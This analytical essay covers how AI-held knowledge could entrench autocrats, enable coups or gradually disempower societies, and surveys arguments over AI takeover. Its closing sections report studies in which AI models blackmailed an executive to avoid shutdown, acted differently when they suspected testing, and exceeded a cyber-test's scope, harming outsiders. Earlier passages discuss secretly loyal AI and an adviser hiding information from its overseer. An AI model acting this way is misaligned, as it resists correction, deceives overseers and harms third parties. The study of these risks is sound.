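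A government can already tax, license, lend and forbid, and ignorance has long been one of the main limits on how precisely it can do so. Knowledge alone could therefore turn its broad authority over an economy into detailed control, though people put in less effort and invent less when they can't keep the results. Companies would have to gain such authority through politics. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025), in slides for their paper on Hayek, list lobbying, control of the media and weaker trade unions among the ways economic power becomes political power.

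## Turning knowledge into political control

A government already has the authority that a company would have to win through politics, but it often doesn't know who would resist it. Rulers have fallen to crowds they didn't expect and to officers they trusted. An AI that understood the population could reduce this uncertainty for a ruler, or for a small group that wants to replace one. To control the population, they would need to know what people would do as well as what they think, and have someone to carry out their orders.

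### A list of everyone who disagrees

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that a powerful enough AI could probably break into any computer system and read the world's electronic communications. It could also follow spoken conversations if someone built or took over enough recording devices. It might then produce "a complete list of anyone who disagrees with the government", including people who had never shown their disagreement in anything they said or did. By following opinion across millions of people, it could detect disloyalty as it formed, and the government could stamp it out before it grew.

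In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei adds that an AI could infer the innermost details of every citizen's life from widely available information, so it might not have to break into anything. He presents these as possibilities and reports no tests of them.

A list of opponents is easier to compile than a list of plotters, because opponents are often common, while plotters are rare, and false alarms tend to outnumber correct identifications when the targets are rare. Suppose 30 million of a country's 100 million adults oppose the government, and an AI correctly identifies 80% of opponents and 80% of supporters. It would list 38 million people as opponents, and 24 million of them would be actual opponents. But no government can arrest 38 million people, and most of them would never act against it, so the ruler would still need to know which of them would act, and when.

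### Who would join in, and when

People often decide whether to protest by looking at how many others already have. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others that person needs to see join first. The threshold is low for someone who cares a great deal about the cause or has little to lose from an arrest.

Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would report a mob in one case and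 a lone troublemaker in the other.

If *r*(*t*) is the share of the crowd taking part at time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the second crowd this happens at 1%, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or lower.

A ruler who knew every threshold could therefore prevent the riot by influencing one person, perhaps with a threat or a better job. That person would have to be near the start of the chain, since raising a threshold from 50 to 51 would still leave 50 people rioting. But a tiny error could ruin the plan. Suppose the ruler raises one person's threshold from 1 to 2 and expects a single rioter, but his AI has listed someone else's threshold as 2 when it is really 1. The misjudged person joins the first rioter, and the riot then spreads to all 100 people.

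Real crowds don't have exactly one person at each threshold. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulated crowds of 100 drawn at random from a population with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. Granovetter had found a tipping point at these values. In about a quarter of the crowds, nearly everyone joined, and in the rest the movement failed. A ruler who knew the population's exact average and standard deviation would still not know what a particular crowd would do.

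These models assume that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko also tried a version in which people sometimes join too early or hold back too long. The probability that someone takes part is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m · (T − L)))

Here *T* is the person's threshold, *L* is the percentage of the crowd already taking part, and *m* is how strictly people follow their thresholds. With *m* at 0.2, people depart from their thresholds only about 3% of the time on average. But in the crowd whose riot ended with one person, each of the two people with a threshold of 2 would now have a 45% chance of joining at the next step, so the riot could spread despite the gap in thresholds.

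This small amount of randomness made the simulated crowds more predictable. Crowds with an average threshold of 25, most of which had failed before, now reached full participation within about 25 rounds, and crowds of 1,000 did so in about ten. Participation also began in some crowds where nobody was willing to go first, because someone eventually went first by chance. Groups of ten stayed almost as unpredictable as before.

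If real people behave like this, a ruler could forecast a mass protest from the general mood, without knowing each person's threshold. But he could not reliably stop it by winning over one person, and the same method would be little help in forecasting what ten generals will do. These results come from simulations, though, and it is hard to measure how many others a real person would need to see protesting before joining in.

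A ruler can also deter the whole crowd at once. Fear of arrest raises everyone's threshold for joining, and censorship hides how many people have already joined. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors often left criticism of the government online but deleted posts that might lead to collective action. That policy makes sense if the danger comes from people finding one another, and it doesn't require a list of who disagrees.

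### Opinions that people hide

Thresholds help explain why revolutions surprise people. The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) that people who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak. He called this preference falsification. A government can therefore seem secure until a minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger. A few more people then speak up, which encourages others, and support for the government collapses. Afterwards the revolution looks inevitable, because everyone can see how many people were unhappy.

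Fear therefore protects a ruler but also keeps him ignorant. Suppose 3% of people in a survey say they oppose the government. The true figure is 6% if half of its opponents dare to say so, but 60% if only one in twenty does. A ruler who punishes critics more harshly will see the 3% fall, but he can't tell whether people have changed their minds or just become more careful.

Researchers can estimate the hidden share without asking anyone to reveal their own view. They give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus one sensitive statement, and ask only how many are true for them. If the average is 1.8 with the short list and 2.4 with the long one, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in China. When asked directly, more than 90% of respondents said they supported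 the Communist Party, but using the lists, the researchers estimated its support at between 50% and 70%.

This method gives a total but doesn't name anyone. An AI with access to private messages could do more, because it could compare what a woman says in a work meeting with what she writes to her sister. Such comparisons might be the most valuable information an AI could give an autocrat, and they would make the first half of Amodei's claim plausible for people who confide in someone electronically.

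Even if the AI knew her opinion, it would still have to work out her threshold, which depends on what she would do if 10,000 people were already in the square. She may not know that herself. A few months after the Berlin Wall fell, the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked East Germans whether they had expected such a revolution a year earlier. About three-quarters, many of whom had taken part, said it had come as a complete surprise.

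People's willingness to keep pretending can also change. In an interview with Mounk, Kuran said that people dislike hiding their preferences, and that how much they dislike it depends on the person and the situation. A price rise or a death in custody could lower a million people's thresholds overnight, so the AI would have to update its estimates constantly. It would also have few past uprisings to learn from if the government had been good at preventing them.

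### Cameras and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI already helps a government prevent protests comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with almost 3 million government purchasing contracts. It identified about 28,000 contracts between public security agencies and companies that make facial recognition AI. One police department, for example, bought a system meant to cover at least 30 million people.

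Agencies bought more of this AI in the quarter after local unrest. To check that unrest was the cause, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people gather outdoors but has no obvious effect on whether the police want new software. Purchases also rose after unrest that they could attribute to the weather.

They used the weather again to test whether the AI curbed unrest, because places with more unrest buy more AI and comparing them directly with other places would mislead. Weather suited to protest raised unrest less where the police had already bought more AI. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect. Police agencies that bought more AI also hired fewer officers afterwards and shifted towards skilled desk jobs.

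This is good evidence that the technology reduced unrest, but it doesn't show that the police foresaw anything. They might have used the cameras to find organisers in advance, to arrest people afterwards, or to frighten people into staying at home. Only the first is the kind of early intervention Amodei describes. Beraja and colleagues also don't believe that AI is the main source of China's political stability. People who stay at home because of a camera may be just as angry, in which case the government faces fewer protests but has less warning of discontent.

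*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), by the political scientist Xu Xu, studies how a government's spending also changes when it can identify its opponents. A ruler who doesn't know who is dangerous has to keep everyone reasonably content, for example with schools and clinics, while one who does know can deal with the dangerous few and spend less on the rest. Suppose a province has a million people, and spending $100 on each keeps them quiet, for a total of $100 million. If the government can find the 1,000 people most likely to start a revolt, and watching or imprisoning each of them costs $20,000, it can get the same result for $20 million.

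Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they received digital surveillance systems with counties that didn't have them yet. After receiving the systems, counties spent more on public security, arrested more political activists, and provided fewer public goods. So a ruler's greater knowledge can hurt even people the police never take an interest in, through the loss of public goods.

### What the Stasi knew

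East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, came closer than any earlier organisation to watching a whole society. In 1989 it had about 90,000 employees and at least 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million, or around one employee or informer for every 60 people. That June, it estimated that about 2,500 people were active in opposition groups and that about 60 formed the hard core. On 31 August its head, Erich Mielke, asked his regional commanders whether an uprising like the one in 1953 might break out the next day. One commander assured him that it wouldn't, because the Stasi was there to prevent it.

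On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The Wall opened a month later. The Stasi had a good list of the people most ready to protest, those with the lowest "thresholds" in Granovetter's terms, but not of the tens of thousands who would join once others had. An AI reading everyone's messages would surely have found much more of the discontent than informers did.

But ignorance was only part of the regime's problem. The Stasi had reported growing discontent to the leadership. Erich Honecker, who led the country until that October, later said he had paid little attention to the reports because he could get the same information from Western media. Tens of thousands of people were leaving through Hungary, which had opened its border with Austria. A better forecast might have persuaded Honecker to make concessions earlier, but the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, would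 still not have sent troops to save the government.

Using informers to watch people also did lasting damage. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared counties on either side of the borders between East German districts, some of which had recruited more informers than others. Long after reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted each other and public institutions less. They also earned less and were more likely to be unemployed. An AI wouldn't need informers, so it might do less harm to trust between friends, but it would almost certainly still harm trust in institutions once people knew what it was for.

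### Can a ruler believe the AI?

Honecker had accurate reports and ignored them. In *Spirals of Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, 2022), Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace warn that autocrats may make the opposite mistake by trusting AI because it seems to free them from flattering officials, even though it learns from data that their own policies have distorted. In a democracy, elections, protests and a free press can show leaders that they are wrong. An autocrat who has suppressed these has less to check the AI against.

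Suppose censors delete 95% of complaints about a wage cut. An AI that reads only what is left may conclude that the cut was popular and recommend another. Or suppose two towns are equally disloyal, but the police distrust the northern one and send 90% of their officers there. They will make about 90% of their arrests there too. An AI that learns from those arrests will advise the police to keep looking in the north, and each year's arrests will seem to confirm its advice.

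One reply is that a powerful AI would not have to depend on such records. A local official can easily invent a harvest figure, but would find it much harder to fake satellite images of the fields, the lorries' fuel purchases and thousands of private conversations among farmers. This reply is convincing for facts that leave physical traces. A ruler could learn from an AI about empty warehouses that no official would dare to mention.

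The argument is less convincing for loyalty. Private conversations are honest only while people believe they are private. Once a few people go to prison for jokes they sent to friends, others will stop joking, use code or meet outdoors without their phones. Some will praise the government to their friends in case the AI is reading. The AI could notice some of this, since a man who stops complaining on the day of an arrest is unlikely to have changed his mind. But it would have to infer more of what people think, because they would write less of it in their messages.

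The AI's findings also reach the ruler through people, who may alter them. A technician whose model shows that 60% of army officers dislike the president may adjust the model rather than report the result. A ruler could ask the AI directly, but its developers might have trained it to please him or to protect them. To check, he could have several teams build separate systems and compare them, or ask questions he already knew the answers to. An autocrat who took these precautions would probably be much better informed than his predecessors. The improvement would probably be smallest for information about the people closest to him, because they have the most reason to hide what they think and know the most about how he tries to find out.

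### The people who carry out orders

Even a ruler who knew exactly who was against him would need other people to act on that knowledge. On 9 October 1989, thousands of police, soldiers and militia were waiting in Leipzig. Local leaders asked Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer in time, and let the protesters pass. Soldiers also have thresholds for refusing orders, because refusing is much more dangerous for the first soldier than for the thousandth.

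In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, an institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, discussed with Gultasli how soldiers and officials can check a ruler's power. A soldier can refuse an illegal order, and officials who receive a doubtful order to spy on the public can question its legality and delay carrying it out. Each of them therefore holds a little of the ruler's power. If the government could replace them with AI systems built for complete obedience, the ruler would regain that power.

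Human officers may judge the same order differently, so a ruler can never be sure how many will obey, but a thousand copies of one AI would probably all respond in much the same way. If the ruler had tested one copy and found it obedient, he would have little reason to fear that refusal would spread through the rest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that even dictators now depend on a coalition of supporters who can abandon them. An automated army and bureaucracy would let them rule with far fewer supporters.

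*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways this could lead to a coup, even in an established democracy. A head of state or military commander could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal to him personally. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties to himself into its AI systems. These systems could pass every safety test, then seize power for him after the army deployed them. Or a few officials or executives could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use its skill in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power until they could take full control.

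A small conspiracy is also easier to hide, just as a blackmailer with few victims is less likely to be exposed. The plotters could use knowledge of the society to identify which judges would object, which generals were wavering and which ministers had something to hide. But MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the surveillance that finds dissenters could also find a group planning a coup, provided that whoever runs the surveillance is not part of the plot.

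How realistic this is depends on the job. AI can already do much of the reading and filing that Stasi employees did, and the Chinese police agencies that hired fewer officers may be an early example of such replacement. Holding a street, guarding a prison or arresting a general takes physical force, and no government yet has an automated army that could do this nationwide. Until one does, a ruler can use AI to identify soldiers likely to refuse orders and post them elsewhere, but he still needs enough others to obey.

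Hadshar told the interviewer Qureshi in December 2025 that power could also become concentrated without a coup. In the future she imagines for the United States, elections continue, but parties use AI from a few large companies to help choose their candidates, and the candidates mainly compete over what the state will give people who no longer have jobs. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what voters believe. The group benefits less from knowing who its opponents are than from no longer needing their work, which means they can't put pressure on it by striking.

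Hadshar accepts that almost everyone would lose from this, including many people who are now powerful, so they have good reason to prevent it. She worries that they may not notice in time, because AI will also affect how they make sense of events. Amodei considers AI companies less dangerous than governments. The companies have the models, the computers and many millions of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would have to build would be illegal or at least very suspicious.

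Past totalitarian governments didn't last, but AI could make future ones last longer. Hadshar points out that Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies and that the Soviet Union competed visibly with countries that did better. If one power controlled the whole world, it would have no such rivals. Amodei thinks repression could last even in a world of several powers, because each could subdue its own people, who would have no powerful AI of their own to fight back with.

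### The case for watching everyone

Some people think much more complete surveillance might be worth its dangers. Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" proposes that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and governing itself globally. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could release nuclear energy by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Deterrence would not have helped much, since some people don't care whether they survive.

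Suppose one person in a million would use such a weapon. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 8,000 attackers. If police stopped 99% of them, 80 cities would still be destroyed. Police would have to stop about 99.99% to expect fewer than one successful attack. The argument therefore supports near-total monitoring rather than a slight increase in ordinary monitoring, and in this one respect the authorities would need to be close to literally omniscient.

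Biology may pose a real version of this danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's view that as AI makes biological weapons easier to produce, there is a serious risk of a major attack within a few years, possibly with millions of casualties. He also thinks defence is at a disadvantage, because a disease spreads by itself while people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment.

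The price is not prohibitive. Bostrom calculated that if his system of wearable cameras and microphones cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output, or about $1.1 trillion a year for 8 billion people. He thought it might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. Patel estimated that having AI read the footage from one camera would cost $315 a year, more than twice what Bostrom allowed per person for the whole system. But AI prices are falling so fast that reading the footage may soon cost less than $140. Someone would still have to supply and maintain 8 billion devices and check what the AI flagged.

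It is much less clear whether monitoring everyone would be worth the money. Nobody has yet found a technology as cheap and destructive as the one Bostrom imagined. Governments could guard against the dangers that do exist by watching materials and equipment instead of people, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend defences such as ultraviolet light that disinfects indoor air and stockpiles of protective equipment, neither of which requires knowing what anyone is doing. Monitoring would also have to work everywhere, because one country that stayed out could shelter attackers. That would take something close to a world government, which would remove the foreign rivals that helped bring down earlier tyrannies.

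The choice comes down to two probabilities that nobody knows. Let *p* be the chance that monitoring prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, *q* the chance that it leads to a lasting tyranny, and *w* how bad that tyranny would be compared with the catastrophe. Leaving aside the money, monitoring is worthwhile only if

p > q · w

If the tyranny would be half as bad as the catastrophe and has a 20% chance of happening, monitoring would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than ten percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who expects cheap weapons of mass destruction soon could reasonably accept monitoring, but someone else who agreed about the weapons could reasonably refuse it because they think a government with such a system would almost certainly abuse it.

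AI might lower *q*. Human officers who watch people in their homes see everything, and they can gossip about it or use it for blackmail. An AI could in principle watch for a few things, such as someone culturing a dangerous virus, and delete all other footage without showing it to anyone. But whoever controlled the AI's instructions could add political meetings to the list without changing the cameras or the AI.

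## When the AI itself holds the knowledge

A ruler who asks an AI which officers are loyal gives it some power over who commands the army, even if the AI has no aims beyond answering the question. An AI can gain power this way because people follow advice they can't check. Many writers on AI risk fear that an AI with aims of its own would deliberately use what it knows to take control.

### Who really decides

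*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. People lower in an organization can have real authority because they know more than those above them. For example, shareholders formally control a company's directors, but directors often approve whatever the executives propose, and the executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

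In the economists' model, an overseer and an adviser examine the same options, and each learns either everything about them or nothing. If the overseer is informed, she picks her favourite. If she isn't, she approves the adviser's favourite, because a blind choice could turn out much worse. Let *E* be the probability that the overseer is informed and *e* the probability that the adviser is. The adviser's recommendation then settles this share of decisions:

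(1 − E) · e

Suppose a minister awards 1,000 contracts a year and understands the bids in 5% of cases, while her AI understands them in 99%. She signs every contract but makes only about 50 of the choices herself. The AI's recommendation settles about 940, and in the other ten or so neither knows enough to award anything.

How much this matters depends on how well their aims agree. Let α be the share of the best possible benefit that the minister gets, on average, when the AI gets its favourite option. If her own favourite is always worth 100 to her, her average benefit is

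100 · (E + (1 − E) · e · α)

| How the minister uses the AI | Her average benefit |
|---|---|
| Follows it, and their aims agree completely (α = 1) | 99 |
| Follows it, α = 0.5 | 52 |
| Follows it, α = 0.1 | 14 |
| Ignores it | 5 |

When the AI and the overseer have the same aims, the AI's power is harmless, because it picks what she would have picked if she had understood the bids. When α is 0.5, she loses nearly half the benefit but still does about ten times better than she would by ignoring the AI. An adviser whose aims are quite different from the overseer's can therefore keep its real authority for a long time, because she would do worse without its advice.

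This version of the model assumes that the AI's favourite never harms the minister. If a recommendation is worth 1 to her with probability *q* and otherwise costs her *L*, she should follow it only if

q > L / (1 + L)

If a bad contract costs a minister nine times as much as a good one gains her, following the AI's recommendations benefits her on average only if *q*, the probability that a recommendation is good for her, is above 90%. But if she can't tell good recommendations from bad ones, she may not know *q* either.

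An overseer also has less reason to check when her adviser is good. In the model, her gain from a little more checking is proportional to 1 − αe. If their aims agree, this factor is 0.5 with a human adviser who understands half the bids and 0.01 with the AI, so she gains one-fiftieth as much from reading the bids herself. If the AI's aims later drift from hers, perhaps after an update, she may take a long time to notice.

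Aghion and Tirole also ask when an adviser would want to help the overseer learn more. Let β be the share of its own best possible benefit that the adviser gets when the overseer chooses her favourite option. If she can overrule the adviser, it gains from her being better informed only if β is greater than *e*, the probability that the adviser itself is informed. An adviser who is informed half the time would gain if β were 0.6, but one who is informed 99% of the time would gain only if β were above 0.99. An almost omniscient adviser therefore has a reason to keep the overseer ignorant even if their aims differ only slightly.

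An AI with no aims has no such reason, but training could unintentionally have a similar effect. If developers reward an AI whenever the minister approves its advice, it may learn to present the bids in whatever way wins her approval.

Aghion and Tirole note that an uninformed overseer like the minister can still refuse to approve anything until her adviser gives her evidence that rules out the harmful options. This works if she can verify the evidence, as she can with a bidder's bank balance but not with the AI's judgement that the bidder will survive a recession.

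### Losing control gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a whole society could end up in the minister's position. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work, the pressure to serve people weakens, and any firm or country that keeps slower humans in charge falls behind its competitors. The changes also reinforce one another, since companies that no longer need workers can lobby for laws that suit them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) puts such dangers in a separate class of "systemic" risks, which can arise without any single AI behaving badly.

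People might keep all their formal rights and still vote, sit on boards and sign contracts, while the reasons behind the decisions lay in systems they couldn't check. A ruler who relies on an automated army also no longer needs people's work, but he at least knows what he wants from the army, whereas in gradual disempowerment perhaps nobody chose the outcome.

Taking control back becomes harder with time. In another version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the overseer can reverse a decision afterwards, but reversing it also harms her, so she does it only when the decision has harmed her more. A welfare office that replaces 400 caseworkers with an AI could rehire them in the first year. Ten years later, few of them remember the job and nobody has trained successors, so the office may tolerate mistakes that would once have made it return to caseworkers.

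Even people who know what is going wrong may be unable to use their formal authority. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, which it had the right to do. More than 90% of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. The board gave way because the company depended on people who supported him. An AI that runs a country's hospitals and power grid could become as hard to dismiss, even if it did nothing to protect itself.

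Dependence can also be harmless. Most people can't check how their water company treats the water, but they can see whether it makes them ill, and a government can replace the company. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues more generally that delegation amounts to permanent disempowerment only if people lose their influence and every realistic way of getting it back. Kulveit and colleagues offer a plausible account of how that might happen, but nobody has measured how far this has gone, or shown that people would fail to use their own AI advisers to notice and resist it.

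*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* uses an American court case to examine how long people can treat an AI as only an adviser. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, when deciding a sentence. Judges had to be warned about its limitations and could not let its score determine the sentence. Later research found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers, so a judge lost little by disagreeing with it. Disagreeing with an AI that was right 99% of the time would usually be a mistake, and a judge might find it hard to justify.

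People might accept such an AI on its record without understanding it. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. But someone has to be able to judge the record, and when an AI shapes a whole economy, it is hard to know how the economy would have done without it. Better tools for inspecting the AI would help only if people could follow the reasoning they revealed. According to the paper, these problems remain even if the AI sincerely tries to do its job.

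### The case for a takeover

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an AI that isn't trying to do its job. He uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its owner dominate the world completely. He lists six skills that could produce such a lead: improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. An AI would not need all six at first, because if it were good enough at improving itself, it could acquire the rest.

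Whether an AI's lead becomes decisive depends on how fast it improves. If one AI is six months ahead of its rivals and takes a month to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, the rivals can't catch up in time. If that takes ten years, several AIs will probably get there at about the same time, and possibly none will be able to dominate the others.

Bostrom expects a conflict because having more resources and not being switched off would help an AI achieve almost any goal. An AI might therefore seek power as a means, without hatred or ambition. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that whether a capable AI would do so depends on its objective and the constraints it operates under.

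Knowledge of society would mainly help an AI with three of the skills Bostrom lists: strategy, manipulation and making money. The evidence suggests that each has limits, because opponents react, most of the effect of a persuasive conversation fades within a year, and a trader's profits depend on how much other people are willing to lose. Hacking, research and self-improvement depend more on understanding machines and nature, which don't change their behaviour in response to a forecast. An AI that knew everything about a society but could invent nothing new would probably gain a great deal of real authority, but would have much less chance of overpowering a society that decided to resist.

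Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the bleakest version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, rather than by writing in its aims directly. They argue that many different sets of aims could produce the same good behaviour. Evolution selected humans for having children, for example, but humans invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to end up with similarly unintended aims, to prefer using the world's resources for those aims over keeping humans alive, and to win any conflict that resulted.

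They don't claim to know how the AI would win. A beginner who plays a top chess program can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who demands an exact plan before taking the danger seriously. It is weaker as evidence that the AI would win, because both chess players start with the same pieces, while an AI would start with no territory or army, running on machines that other people own. An AI also couldn't practise taking over the world the way chess programs practise by playing millions of games.

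### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their reply on this difference. They separate capability, which is what an AI can do, from power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. People today are far more powerful than their ancestors of 10,000 years ago, mostly because of technology and institutions rather than better brains. On this view, we should try to keep AI from acquiring power, which may be possible even if its capabilities keep growing.

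Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that an AI will have to earn trust. A company would test an AI on less important work before letting it run factories, and an AI that seized resources whenever it could would fail those tests. People who fear a takeover answer that an AI clever enough to plan one would also be clever enough to behave well until it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on with tests and monitoring, so the dispute is partly about whether those methods will keep working as AIs become more capable.

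Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The best AI systems have since roughly matched the best human forecasters, so the first prediction is close to failing but hasn't clearly failed. The persuasion experiments don't settle the second, because people who change their opinion on a policy or give a little more to charity are hardly acting against their own interests.

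The hardest question for their view is whether people would withhold power at all. A company that lets its AI sign contracts without waiting for a manager may beat one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that customers, courts and regulators punish firms whose systems cause harm, and that organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Their reply is more reassuring about accidents, which people can see, than about an AI that performs well while its real authority grows.

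Others object that knowledge achieves nothing without time, experiments and the means to act on it. In a 2008 essay, the writer Kevin Kelly called the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". If a new drug takes two years of analysis and eight years of trials, an AI that did all the analysis instantly would cut the total only from ten years to eight. Experiments on a society are often even slower. A tax reform, for example, may take years to show its full effects.

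A defender of the takeover argument can reply that better thinking also reduces the number of experiments needed. If nine in ten drug candidates fail in trials, an AI that picked the right one first would avoid nine failures, though it would still have to run the successful trial. An AI with money can also pay people to do physical work, and they may not care who employs them, while robots may eventually do the rest of that work.

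Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Tens of thousands of the Aztecs' local enemies fought on his side, and smallpox killed a large part of the population. People who think an AI takeover is possible cite cases like this to show that a small group can defeat an empire. Cortés's success depended on knowledge of the society, in particular who hated whom, and on the Aztecs' enemies being willing to fight. An AI would need a comparable split among humans, and Cortés's local allies had no warning of what would follow.

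Both sides are partly right. An AI far better than people at everything would still need control of machines, money or people to have power. But many organisations already have reasons to hand over that control. Whether AI gains dangerous power depends at least as much on how quickly they do so, and whether they can take back control, as on how capable the AI becomes.

### A secret found in an email

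*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, tested what an AI might do with a useful secret. It put AI models in charge of email at an invented company, with instructions to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was changing its goals, that an executive planned to shut the AI down that afternoon and replace it, and that he was having an affair.

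Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some other models rarely did. The models had no instructions to blackmail anyone, and some noted in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical but did it anyway. The models almost never blackmailed him when the emails contained neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals.

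The test was highly artificial. The researchers put the secret, the threat and the deadline close together in a short set of emails, and left the AI few other ways to avoid being replaced. Models may have treated the affair as a clue they were meant to use, as in a story. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. This is worrying because it suggests that tests can understate the problem, though what a model states about its situation doesn't prove what drives its behaviour. Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

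The rates of 80% and 96% are therefore weak evidence of how often an AI would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. They do show that a model without knowledge of a whole society can find a secret in one email among routine correspondence, recognise whom it gives power over, and use it without being told to.

Newer models do better on this test. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, Anthropic reported that the model almost never misbehaved in such scenarios. But it often said that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, misbehaviour increased in some tests, though it often stayed below the level of earlier models. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

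In a later case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected people and organisations outside it. The Institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models were off.

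In about a fifth of the runs, the model overstepped its limits while doing an assigned task, not while trying to rule anyone. People disagree about what such incidents mean. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a critic's complaint that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming a "misconfiguration", not misaligned goals, for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, a claim the company later withdrew. A faulty set-up can explain how a model could reach outsiders, but not why it went beyond its task once it could.

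### How close real systems are

Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for people who work in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe, undetected misalignment affecting everything they do is "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, the company thinks it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It also accepts that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

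METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, checked this reasoning in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

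The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which limited how much they could check. That version contained examples missing from the public one, and these made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

Better measurements might not exist yet. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control or seize it. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. This would be Goodhart's law again, this time with the AI being measured and its overseers relying on the score.

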